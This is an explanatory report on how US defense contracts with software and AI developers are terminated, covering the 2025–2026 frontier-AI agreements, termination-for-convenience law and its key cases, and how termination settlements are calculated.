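# How Easily Defense Contracts with Technology Firms Can Be Unwound

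## What has to be undone when a defense technology contract ends

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, buys software, cloud computing and artificial intelligence from private companies under contract. One side may want to end a contract because a better product appears, Congress cuts a budget, or the company and the government quarrel over how the military may use the product. Unwinding the relationship means reaching the point where neither side depends on the other, which can take much longer than ending the contract.

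### The parties and the paper

The buyer is an agency, which for the best-known AI agreements is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that brings data tools and AI into the armed forces. An agency acts through a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and end a federal contract, so a general who dislikes a product cannot cancel the contract.

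The prime contractor contracts directly with the government and may buy part of what it delivers from subcontractors, whose contracts are with the prime, not the government. AI work usually also involves a cloud host, the company whose data centers run the model. A single developer can hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a prime contractor to CDAO. It is also a junior member of a team led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that by June 2025 Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud at the highest security classification. Canceling any one of these arrangements would not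 necessarily affect the other two.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which supplies the standard clauses. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) has announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to completely overhaul the FAR.

A contract under these rules commits the government to less than its headline figure suggests. It starts with a base period, which may be followed by option periods that the contractor has agreed to in advance and the government can take up or decline. Stryker, a medical equipment maker, had a five-year base contract with one five-year option, which the government took up in July 2025. Had the government declined, the contract would have expired with nothing to terminate, which is about the cheapest way to exit.

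Under many contracts, the agency also buys nothing at signing. The contract sets the terms, and the agency places orders as needs arise. The Marine Corps gave Ternion Corp. a five-year, $17 million contract for simulation software but committed no money on the contract itself, only on later task orders. This award and the previous example both appear in the War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025).

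The ceiling is the upper limit on all spending under the agreement. The obligation is the sum the government has legally committed so far, and it can be far smaller. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a contract for new avionics in the T-6A training aircraft with a ceiling of $2.18 billion, of which the Air Force obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4 percent, at signing. A July contract to maintain Tinker Air Force Base had a value of $464 million and an initial obligation of $15,000. The ceiling is therefore a very poor estimate of the money a company will lose if its contract ends.

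Most of the FAR does not apply to the AI developers' prototype agreements. These are other transaction agreements, which defense agencies use for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and the parties negotiate the exit terms themselves. The Pentagon has lately favored such agreements because they are quick. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites one expert who said they are also a perfect vehicle for sweetheart deals.

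### Four things that end at different times

The legal agreement is the easiest of the four to end. It requires the firm to deliver and the government to pay. A contracting officer can usually end it with a written notice, because the government keeps the right to end almost any procurement contract whenever that is in its interest.

Use of the product has to be ended separately. People log in to it daily, other software calls on it, and another company may have built it into its own system. Use stops when someone removes the product and the users have a substitute or learn to do without it.

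To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may have access to classified information. It also needs cleared employees and often approved rooms and computers. These all remain when the contract ends. Someone has to account for the classified material, and the clearances may still be needed for other contracts.

The last thing to undo is dependence, which runs both ways. The government depends on a supplier if it cannot do the work as well without the product. The supplier depends on the government if it cannot easily replace the revenue, or if it has shaped its staff and product around that one customer. A party is locked in when it would rather leave but stays because leaving is too hard. No document can end dependence. It can fade years before the contract ends if a good rival comes along, and it can also outlast the contract.

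These dates can fall far apart. In an invented example, a small firm called Larkfield makes a program that sorts drone footage. It sells the program directly to a military command and licenses it to a large prime contractor, which has built it into the classified system that the command's analysts use. On a Monday in March, the contracting officer sends Larkfield a termination notice, and the direct contract is over by evening.

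Ending the contract takes a day, but ending the use of Larkfield's program takes seven months. The analysts still have the program on their screens and notice no change, because the prime contractor's contract with the government and its license from Larkfield are both still in force. The prime needs until the end of September to fit another program and obtain an authorization to operate, the official approval a system must have before it runs on a government network. Larkfield's engineers keep their clearances all summer because the prime needs them to fix faults. The program is gone in October, but the command and Larkfield still depend on each other. The new program misses things the old one caught, and Larkfield, which used to earn 40 percent of its revenue from the command, is laying people off.

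In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from specified government systems or contracts on security grounds. Six months later, on September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

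A contract may not be as easy to leave as its termination clause suggests, and the difficulty may differ for the agency, the developer and the prime contractor. The contracts of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are a useful case because they have large stated dollar values but small commitments behind them, and one of the relationships has already broken down.

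### What the AI developers have signed

OpenAI's prototype agreement appeared in the notices for June 16, 2025, and those with Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a company named AIQ Phase LLC appeared in the notices for July 14, although all four are usually dated to July. CDAO (2025) announced the four partners on July 14 as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so AIQ Phase is evidently the entity through which xAI signed.

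The terms of the four agreements are identical in the official notices. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, of which the government obligated $1,999,998, about one percent, at signing. In total, the government obligated about $8 million against ceilings of $800 million. The companies preferred to cite the ceilings, as Kelly (2025) did in announcing Google's award in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*.

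Public records show little additional money later. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the commercial database entry for OpenAI's agreement, still listed total obligations of about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. By then the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic's agreement, lists the same $2.0 million and an end date of July 2027, but nobody has updated it since August 2025, so it doesn't show what happened to the agreement after the dispute. These records may well miss classified spending, and they cover only one kind of deal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the defense work of nine AI firms, chosen for their links to recent CDAO awards, and nearly all of that must flow through other agreements.

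The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. It describes four Pentagon agreements, worth $2 million each, that covered more than access to software. The companies were to brief officials on where AI is heading, forecast risks and join tabletop exercises. The government in turn could share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Ending an agreement can stop further briefings, but each side will still know what it has already learned from the other.

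#### Supply through other companies

These models reached soldiers and analysts mainly through routes other than the prototype agreements. CDAO's July 2025 announcement also mentioned models inside existing military platforms, including Ask Sage, Advana and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies for battlefield awareness and target recognition. When Anthropic announced its own award, it said that Claude was already part of mission workflows on classified networks through Palantir, and that Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, ran on Amazon Web Services for agencies across the national security community. Anthropic did not name those agencies or give any sums, which is typical of intelligence work.

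Anthropic's route through Palantir mattered most. Among the developers that first supplied the Pentagon's general AI portal, only Anthropic also had models in classified workflows, and it supplied them through Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Maven has since become a program of record, which gives Palantir long-term funding. Claude's most sensitive military use was therefore inside another company's system, much as Larkfield's program was, so ending the prototype agreement would not by itself have removed Claude.

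#### The classified agreements of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon began signing contracts directly with AI developers for its classified networks, first with xAI and then, on February 27, with OpenAI. OpenAI describes the terms of its deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The military may use the models for all lawful purposes, within stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety controls, and its own cleared engineers help the government use the system. Defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the models.

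If the supplier keeps running the controls and has staff inside the customer's offices, the customer cannot simply keep a copy and carry on after the contract ends. An amended contract text dated February 27, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in the field. Withdrawing them would be a separate task.

The classified work also appears to fall under the 2025 prototype agreement. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the expansion was made through a modification to that agreement, numbered P00003, and both parties signed a document accepting it on February 6. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the text released under that number was an earlier draft, so its wording is poor evidence of what they finally agreed. But if the classified work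 does fall under the prototype agreement, one notice could end it and the prototype work together.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's security tiers for classified cloud computing, but gives no dollar amounts. One stated aim is to prevent "AI vendor lock", and Michael said the same day that relying on any one partner was irresponsible.

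Not all eight companies that signed are working alternatives yet. DefenseScoop could not confirm whether all of them were authorized to deploy on the classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to the defense secretary that Reflection had not yet released an AI model to the public. Several of the others mainly supply chips or data centers, which a developer's model needs but which cannot replace it.

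The unclassified side has widened too. GenAI.mil, the portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for everyday work, had drawn more than 1.3 million users by May. On August 31, 2026 xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported. Company by company, the announced arrangements look like this:

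| Company | 2025 prototype agreement | Agreement for classified networks | Other routes to government users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 14 | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Palantir (now closed for Maven), Amazon Web Services |
| Google | July 14 | May 2026 | GenAI.mil |
| OpenAI | June 16 | February and May 2026 | Microsoft Azure, GenAI.mil |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | July 14 | February and May 2026 | GenAI.mil |
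| Reflection | None | May 2026 | |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | None | May 2026 | Microsoft and Amazon host other developers' models |

The terms on which either side may leave these agreements are mostly secret. The papers The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted, and Warren was still asking in July for the full terms of all eight May agreements. OpenAI has said that it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". It has not published the clauses that determine whether a federal agreement works like any other contract in that respect.

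## How the government ends a contract for its own convenience

The US government can end all or part of most of its procurement contracts when that is in its own interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. Lawyers call this right termination for convenience. The government pays for the work done and for some of the cost of stopping, but not for profit on work not yet done. By contrast, a private company that abandons a contract with another company without cause breaches the contract, and a court can make it pay the profit that the other company expected to earn.

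Agencies have used this right heavily in recent times. *Limitations on the Government's Right to Terminate Government Contracts for Convenience* (Ramish and Maroulis, 2026) cites 13,440 terminated contracts, valued at about $61 billion. The count runs to early January 2026 and comes from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

### The notice and what follows from it

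Fixed-price contracts, in which the contractor agrees in advance what it will charge, usually include the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). This clause lets the government end the work if "the Contracting Officer determines that a termination is in the Government's interest". The officer then delivers a written notice stating how much of the work is terminated and when the termination takes effect. The clause sets no minimum notice period, and the officer need not hold a hearing or give the contractor a reason. The edition of the regulation that took effect on March 13, 2026 kept the same wording. Similar clauses cover contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs and contracts for commercial products, a category that includes much of the software agencies buy.

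Once the notice arrives, the contractor must stop the work it covers, place no further orders for that work, and end its related subcontracts. It must protect any property in which the government has an interest, and hand over finished and partly finished work if the officer asks. If Larkfield, the invented firm that sorts drone footage, had hired another company to label video for the military command, it would have to cancel that order on the day of the notice.

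The officer can also end part of a contract and leave the rest in force. The contractor must finish the remaining work but has 90 days to ask for a higher price for it. A higher price may be justified if the two parts shared a cost. For example, if Larkfield ran one secure server for two tasks and the command dropped one of them, the price of the other would have to cover the server's full cost. For a smaller cut, the officer may be able to use the contract's Changes clause, which allows adjustments within the general scope of the work.

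Courts accept almost any reason for ending a contract as being in the government's interest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government’s Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) gives examples that include a need that has passed, a mistake in the award, higher costs than expected, a decision to have federal employees do the work, and a ruined business relationship. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience* (2015) adds a contractor's refusal to accept a contract modification. If an AI developer refuses new terms on how the military may use its model, and the dispute ruins its relationship with the Pentagon, the government therefore has two accepted reasons to end the contract.

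The FAR Council, which writes federal procurement rules, proposed in June 2026 to give contractors less time to claim what they are owed after a termination. A contractor now has a year to submit its settlement proposal, which states what it believes the government owes. The new rule would allow 90 days, and the contractor would have to request any extension within the first 60. A contractor that misses the deadline loses the right to appeal the sum the contracting officer then sets, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026).

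The proposed 90-day deadline would be hardest on prime contractors with many suppliers, because a prime has to settle with its subcontractors before it can total its own costs. The recommended deadline for subcontractors' proposals would fall from six months to 30 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). Contracts for commercial products follow separate rules that set no deadline, though contracting officers may apply the 90-day deadline anyway. The proposed rules would not change the government's power to terminate. They give no date for final versions, and the Council is considering renumbering all the clauses, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

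### Quieter ways out

An agency that is in no hurry can decline the next option and let the contract run out. The contractor has no right to the option years, so it usually gets nothing for losing them, although some contracts provide for a charge if the government does not renew. An agency that wants to leave in the second month of a twelve-month period, however, would have to pay for ten more months or terminate the contract.

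Under a contract that works by individual orders, the agency can stop ordering once it has bought the minimum the contract guarantees. The contractor has no claim beyond that minimum. This is the easiest way out because it requires no finding, notice or settlement. Orders already placed remain binding, so the agency has to let them run out or terminate them.

Contractors have little success challenging an agency's decision not to exercise an option to extend a contract. In *Blackstone Consulting, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (2009), a janitorial firm alleged that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, had declined to exercise the options in its contract as bad-faith retaliation. The firm sought the profits it would have earned in the option years, but the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contract disputes with civilian agencies,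 denied the appeal.

A stop-work order is useful mainly when an agency has not decided whether to end a contract, such as during a dispute that the parties may still settle. Under the standard clause, which many but not all contracts contain, the contracting officer can halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. Before the order expires, the officer must either cancel it or terminate the work. If work resumes, the contractor can ask for more time and for the extra costs of the interruption, which may include paying idle staff.

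Sometimes the contractor also wants to end the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2002), the contracting officer must arrange a no-cost settlement instead of sending a termination notice if the contractor will accept the settlement, the government has supplied no property, and neither side owes the other anything. A software company that has delivered little and would rather put its engineers on other work could be released from its contract within days.

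### How a wartime power became a peacetime one

The government first wanted this power so it could stop buying war supplies when a war ended. In the Federal Circuit's *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (1996), Judge Rader traced the power's origins and found an 1863 Army rule that required contracts for food supplies to let the Commissary-General end them whenever he chose. Lawyers usually cite the Supreme Court's *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.* (1876) as the foundation for the power.

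Corliss had two unfinished contracts with the Navy when the Civil War ended. The Navy stopped the work and agreed with the company on a payment for what it had done. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary of the Navy had the power to suspend such contracts and settle with the contractor, because ships and engines take years to build and needs change in the meantime.

Accounts of the case differ on which side objected. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company objected to the suspension and to the reduced payment. Judge Bennett gave a fuller history in the Court of Claims' *Torncello v. United States* (1982), in which the government appealed, arguing that the Navy had no authority to bind it to the settlement. Bennett's version fits the ruling better. If it is right, a contractor seeking payment won the founding case for the government's power to end its contracts.

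In 1917 Congress wrote the power into a statute, which let the president "modify, suspend, cancel, or requisition" any existing or future contract for ships or war material, in return for just compensation. Contracts of the time spelled out the reasons for cancellation. One for Very pistols, which fire signal flares, allowed it if the war ended or was about to end, or if methods of warfare changed.

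By the Second World War, the standard clause no longer listed reasons for termination. The government could end a contract "at any time", but only while the war lasted. The wartime emergency had justified this broad wording, but the military began using such clauses in peacetime contracts in 1950, and by 1967 the regulations required them in most federal procurement contracts, including civilian ones.

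Leaving out the termination-for-convenience clause does not protect a contractor. After the First World War, the Supreme Court held that a company that dealt with the government had implicitly accepted the 1917 statute. In *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read the clause into a contract that lacked it, because regulations required it and the policy behind it was well established. Agreements outside the FAR, such as the AI developers' prototype agreements, have no required clause for a court to read in, so their negotiated wording matters more.

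### The gopher case and the empty promise

*Torncello* concerned the limits of this power. In 1973 Soledad Enterprises won a contract to maintain the grounds and remove refuse at six Navy housing projects around San Diego. The contract also covered pest control, at $500 a call. Soledad had set a high price because the description was open-ended and might have covered expensive jobs, but the Navy needed only gopher control. The Navy gave that work to its own Public Works department, which had bid less for the item in the original competition. Soledad offered to control gophers for $35 a call but still received no calls, and it later went bankrupt.

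The Navy never sent a termination notice. When Soledad's owner claimed breach, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals applied the doctrine of constructive termination, under which judges treat the government's earlier conduct as a termination for convenience. The board concluded that the Navy owed nothing because it had ordered no pest control. The Court of Claims reversed and found a breach. The contract had promised Soledad all of the Navy's pest control work at the six sites, and the Navy had known about the cheaper bid when it signed.

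All six judges agreed on the result, but only three joined Bennett's reasoning. Bennett started from the rule of consideration, under which a contract binds only if each side gives something up. If one side can leave whenever it likes at no cost, it has promised nothing and there is no contract.

The government replied that it did give something up, because it had to send notice and pay for work done. Bennett answered that a constructive termination involves no notice, and that a duty to pay for work done requires no payment if the government orders no work. The government also pointed to its duties to act in good faith and not to abuse its discretion. Bennett wrote that, because courts presume good faith, the first duty amounted to a promise not to harm the contractor deliberately. The second, he reasoned, could not be defined unless some other rule limited the discretion. To save the contract,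 Bennett read a limit into the clause, holding that the government could terminate only if circumstances or the parties' expectations had changed since signing.

The better reply to the objection is that the government normally pays a settlement when it terminates, covering completed work, preparations such as training and tooling, and the cost of winding down. The Congressional Research Service describes this payment as partly the consideration for the right to terminate. The reply seems right for a contractor that has started work, because the government must pay to terminate and both sides knew the price when they signed.

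It works much less well for a company in Soledad's position. Under the clause in many service contracts, the government owes only for services performed before the termination date, so a contractor that never received an order may get nothing. According to Ramish and Maroulis, the later cases have not fully resolved Bennett's concern. The danger is greatest for a company that hires staff or reserves computing power because a high contract ceiling leads it to expect orders.

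### Krygoski and Sigal

Bennett's changed-circumstances test did not last. In 1985 Krygoski Construction won an Army Corps of Engineers contract to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site near Raco, Michigan, with a bid of $414,696. The company then found floor-tile asbestos that the contract did not cover. The Corps estimated from drawings that there were 36,340 square feet of it. Krygoski proposed removing it for $8.78 per square foot, which would have added about $320,000 and raised asbestos work from roughly a tenth of the contract to nearly half.

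The contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel Phillip Johnson, decided that this was a different job from the one the bidders had competed for. Krygoski had done little more than move four pieces of equipment to the site. Johnson terminated the contract for convenience in September 1986 and sought new bids. Krygoski bid $1.2 million and ranked sixth of eight. The winner bid $443,200, and the Corps eventually paid it $542,862.

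The Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for contract suits against the government, applied Bennett's test and found a breach. Its award to Krygoski of $1,456,851, which included lost profits, was three and a half times the original contract price. In 1996 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, reversed. It held that *Torncello* applies only when the government signs a contract it never intends to honor. Otherwise a termination stands unless the contractor proves bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Krygoski could recover its costs, a profit on the work it had done and the expense of winding down.

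Johnson's estimate turned out to be about four times too high, since the site had only about 9,000 square feet of contaminated tile. The error made no difference on appeal, because the court judged the decision by the information Johnson had at the time, and an honest mistake by the government does not make a termination a breach of contract.

The court kept one useful limit, which is that an officer may not terminate a contract "simply to acquire a better bargain from another source". The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals decided *Sigal Construction Corporation v. General Services Administration* (2010) on that ground. In 2003 Sigal won a $36.9 million contract to renovate the State Department's headquarters in Washington. The contract set unit prices for restoration, such as $75 per square foot of wood paneling. GSA had estimated 3,750 square feet of paneling to compare bids, but Sigal's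 survey found 21,500.

In August 2004 GSA's project manager sent Sigal's drawings and specifications to another contractor and asked for a price. The manager forwarded the reply to colleagues and suggested a meeting to "develop strategy to deal with Sigal contract". In October GSA's construction manager suspended most of Sigal's restoration work. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals found that GSA had constructively terminated that part of the contract just to get a better price, and that this was a breach. Sigal had claimed $1,519,803 in lost profits for itself and a subcontractor. The two sides agreed on $1.1 million, including interest and legal fees, and the board entered the award in September 2010, almost six years after the suspension.

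Both disputes began when a building contained far more of a material than the government had estimated. Krygoski's contract had no price for removing floor tile, so the Corps had a reason to reopen the competition, whereas Sigal's had a fixed price for every square foot of paneling, and GSA wanted to pay less for work it had already bought. Sigal's case also casts doubt on a claim in *Krygoski* that officers have no incentive to replace an adequate contractor except to protect competition, because GSA plainly had a financial one. *Wrongful Termination for Convenience Results in a Finding of Breach of Contract* (Hallmark, 2010) points out that GSA could have tried to renegotiate the price under the contract's clause on variations in quantity.

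The government also loses this power when the contract ends. In *Maxima Corp. v. United States* (1988), an agency demanded a refund a year after the contractor had finished the work, arguing that it had constructively terminated the contract. The Federal Circuit refused to let the agency change a completed contract.

### What a dropped contractor has to prove

Bad faith is hard for a contractor to prove. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and for decades they required "well-nigh irrefragable proof" to the contrary, or proof almost impossible to refute. They now equate that phrase with clear and convincing evidence, which must persuade the judge that the allegation is highly probable, while an ordinary contract suit requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The contractor generally has to show that officials acted out of animus or meant to injure it. Earlier cases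 that met the test involved a conspiracy to get rid of someone and "designedly oppressive" conduct.

Abuse of discretion is a broader charge, although judges have often run the two together. They weigh four factors:

- whether the official acted in bad faith, for example by favoring one contractor to the prejudice of another
- whether the decision had a reasonable basis
- how much discretion the official had
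- whether the official broke a law or regulation

The standard clause gives the officer so much discretion that the second and third factors usually favor the government. The contractor's best chance may be to show that the officer did not decide independently. In *TigerSwan, Inc. v. United States* (2014), a security company working in Iraq argued that the contracting officer had deferred to the Pentagon task force the company was supporting. The Court of Federal Claims did not rule on liability, but it said that a failure to decide independently counts toward an abuse of discretion. Freling, a lawyer who described the ruling at the time, also cited a 2013 case in which a contractor won lost profits because the government had shown no legitimate basis for terminating. These cases matter when a political appointee wants to end a contract, because the contracting officer still has to make the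 decision.

A company that thinks the agency dropped it to favor a rival needs evidence like Sigal's that the agency still needed the same work, had already agreed on a price for it, and gave it to someone else only because of cost or preference. This would be hard for an AI developer to show, because competing models differ in ability, safety controls and terms of use. An agency can nearly always say that it wanted a different product, not just a cheaper one.

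Contract law's test is hard to apply when a company believes an agency dropped it for its views. Hallmark summarized the cases as forbidding a termination meant merely to punish a contractor or to avoid dealing with it. Yet a ruined business relationship is an accepted reason to terminate. In principle, an official may end a contract because a quarrel is harming the work, but not to hurt the company. Motives are often mixed, and the presumption of good faith then favors the government.

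A contractor faces an easier standard of proof under the First Amendment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas said that county commissioners had ended his contract because he criticized them in public. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from such retaliation. The contractor must show that their speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The government can win if it shows that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

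Two obstacles remain. The Court of Federal Claims cannot award money for a First Amendment violation alone, so the company would usually have to ask a federal district court for an order against the officials. The government may respond that the case is a contract dispute filed in the wrong court. The company must also distinguish its speech from its bargaining. A public statement about the dangers of autonomous weapons is speech, but a refusal to sell on the customer's terms looks more like a commercial disagreement, over which an agency may end a contract. Anthropic raised a retaliation claim in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it was challenging its designation as a supply-chain risk, not a termination for convenience.

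### Termination for default and the A-12

The government can also terminate for default, when the contractor has failed to perform or is about to. This can save the government money, because a contractor in default may have to repay advances and cover the extra cost of hiring a replacement, and it earns no profit on its preparations. But if the contractor sues, the government has to prove the failure in court. If it cannot, the judge will normally treat the termination as one for convenience, and the government will owe a settlement on those terms. Contractors have a strong reason to contest a default, because it damages their chances of winning other work.

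The Navy's A-12 program shows how badly a termination can go. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract, with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. The companies fell behind schedule and told the Navy that they could not finish within the ceiling. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney declined to rescue the program, and on January 7, 1991, the contracting officer terminated the contract for default. The Navy demanded back about $1.35 billion that it had paid for work it never accepted.

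The companies sued. The trial court ruled that the termination for default was invalid because the decision had come from the Pentagon's leadership rather than from a judgment about the companies' performance. It converted the termination to one for convenience and in 1998 awarded the companies about $1.2 billion. The Federal Circuit overturned that decision in 1999. The trial court then sided with the government in 2001, but the Federal Circuit sent the case back again in 2003. In 2009, the Federal Circuit upheld a second trial court ruling that the companies had defaulted.

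The companies' main defense was that the government had known how to build stealth aircraft from earlier secret programs and had wrongly withheld that knowledge from them. The courts could not examine this defense without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defense, the court should leave the parties where they stood on the day they went to court. The companies could therefore keep the $1.35 billion, and the government did not have to pay the $1.2 billion.

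The parties settled in January 2014, 23 years after the termination. Boeing, which had since bought McDonnell Douglas, supplied three EA-18G electronic warfare aircraft, and General Dynamics gave a $198 million credit toward a destroyer. Together these were worth about $400 million.

The Navy did better financially than it would have under the 1998 judgment, so terminating for default was not clearly a mistake, but it was a gamble. The Navy could have collected as much as $1.35 billion or paid as much as $1.2 billion, plus decades of interest in either case, and its lawyers spent a generation litigating the outcome. A termination for convenience would have left only the settlement amount to argue about. Secrecy could cause the same trouble in a dispute over an AI model that the military says has failed on classified missions, because records of the model's performance might never reach a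 courtroom.

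## What the government owes after a termination

The size of a termination settlement depends on which termination clause the contract contains and how much work the contractor has done. Under the standard clauses, the government does not pay profit on work not done. A contractor can usually recover that profit only by proving that the government breached the contract.

### What the main clauses pay

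Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's main termination clause for fixed-price contracts, the government pays the agreed price for finished work it has accepted. For unfinished work, it pays what the contractor has spent, including preparation costs, plus a fair profit on that spending. It also covers what the contractor owes its subcontractors and the reasonable costs of closing down the work, such as storage and the accounting and legal fees for preparing the claim. The contracting officer then deducts earlier payments and anything the contractor owes the government under the contract. Apart from the closing costs, the contractor cannot receive more than the contract price.

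A fixed-price contract therefore turns into something like a cost-reimbursement contract once the government ends it, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Federal cost rules guide which expenses count, and these can include special equipment with no other use, costs that continue despite reasonable efforts to stop them, and the remaining rent on a lease. If Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, had leased servers for a year to serve the military command, it could claim some of the remaining rent, but only after trying to get out of the lease and subtracting whatever the servers were still worth to it.

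Termination changes less under a cost-reimbursement contract, because the government has already agreed to repay the contractor's allowable costs up to a limit. The contractor recovers its costs to date and the costs of closing down. It can also recover part of its fee, which is its profit on the contract.

Some service contracts contain a much less generous clause, which pays only for services already performed. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (2016), this clause is for fixed-price contracts of any value when the contracting officer expects preparation costs to be low. A company that recruits expensive specialists for such a contract bears the risk that the officer has underestimated those costs.

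Contracts for commercial products and services have a simpler formula. The government pays the share of the price that matches the share of work done, plus any charges the contractor can show resulted directly from the termination, according to *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. If Larkfield sold the command a one-year software subscription for $1.2 million and the command ended it after three months, Larkfield would keep or receive $300,000, plus any such charges.

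If the agency has paid for a subscription in advance, it needs a refund. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) describes how the Defense Department ended its subscription to a legislative affairs publication about three months into an option year. The department deobligated $35,600, meaning it canceled its commitment to spend that money on the contract, but could not show GAO that it had got the money back.

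### A worked settlement

Suppose a company agrees to build a data system for the Air Force at a fixed price of $40 million. It expects to spend $36 million and make a $4 million profit. The contracting officer ends the contract when the company has spent $18 million and received $12 million. The company has delivered nothing yet, and closing down the project will cost it another $0.6 million.

The expected profit is about 11 percent of the expected cost. If the officer allows the same rate on the $18 million already spent, the company earns $2 million in profit. The second column shows the result if the company bid too low and the whole job would have cost $44 million.

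| In millions of dollars | Total cost would have been $36 million | Total cost would have been $44 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Profit, or reduction for expected loss | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Closing costs | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Already paid | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| **Settlement** | **8.6** | **5.0** |

In the profitable case, the government owes $8.6 million. A private buyer that broke the same contract would also owe the remaining $2 million of profit the company would have earned by finishing. Completing the contract would have cost the Air Force another $28 million, so terminating it costs less than a third as much. But termination leaves the Air Force without a working system, and a replacement may cost more than the money saved.

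In the loss-making case, the $40 million price would have covered only about 91 percent of the company's costs, so the officer allows no profit and pays about 91 percent of the $18 million. With this loss adjustment, the company loses about $1.6 million instead of the $4 million it would have lost by finishing, so a termination spares it only part of the cost of a bad bid. Such a company might well welcome a termination, but the government has no duty to end a contract for the contractor's benefit.

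The two settlements differ by $3.6 million even though the company has spent the same amount in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the forecast of what the remaining work would have cost, which can be very hard to make for software that nobody has built before. A higher forecast reduces what the government owes, so the government and the contractor have reason to dispute it.

If the two sides cannot agree on the amount, the contracting officer sets it and the contractor can appeal. The government may make partial payments in the meantime, but a contractor that receives too much must repay the excess with interest.

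Settlements range from nothing to billions of dollars, but the Congressional Research Service cites a GAO finding that termination costs alone are generally not large enough to justify continuing a contract an agency would otherwise end.

### Multiyear contracts and large ceilings

Some contracts commit the government for several years without yearly options. If the agency ends such a contract between fiscal years, dropping all the remaining years, the regulations call this a cancellation, and the contractor receives a cancellation charge. The charge covers money the contractor spent early and planned to recover over the full term, plus a reasonable profit on it.

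For example, a contractor might spend $10 million on equipment for a five-year contract and recover $2 million of it through the price each year. If the agency cancels after two years, the contractor still has $6 million to recover. The contract limits what the agency can be charged for cancelling. This limit, called the cancellation ceiling, falls each year as the contractor recovers its early spending, so cancelling costs the agency less as the contract goes on.

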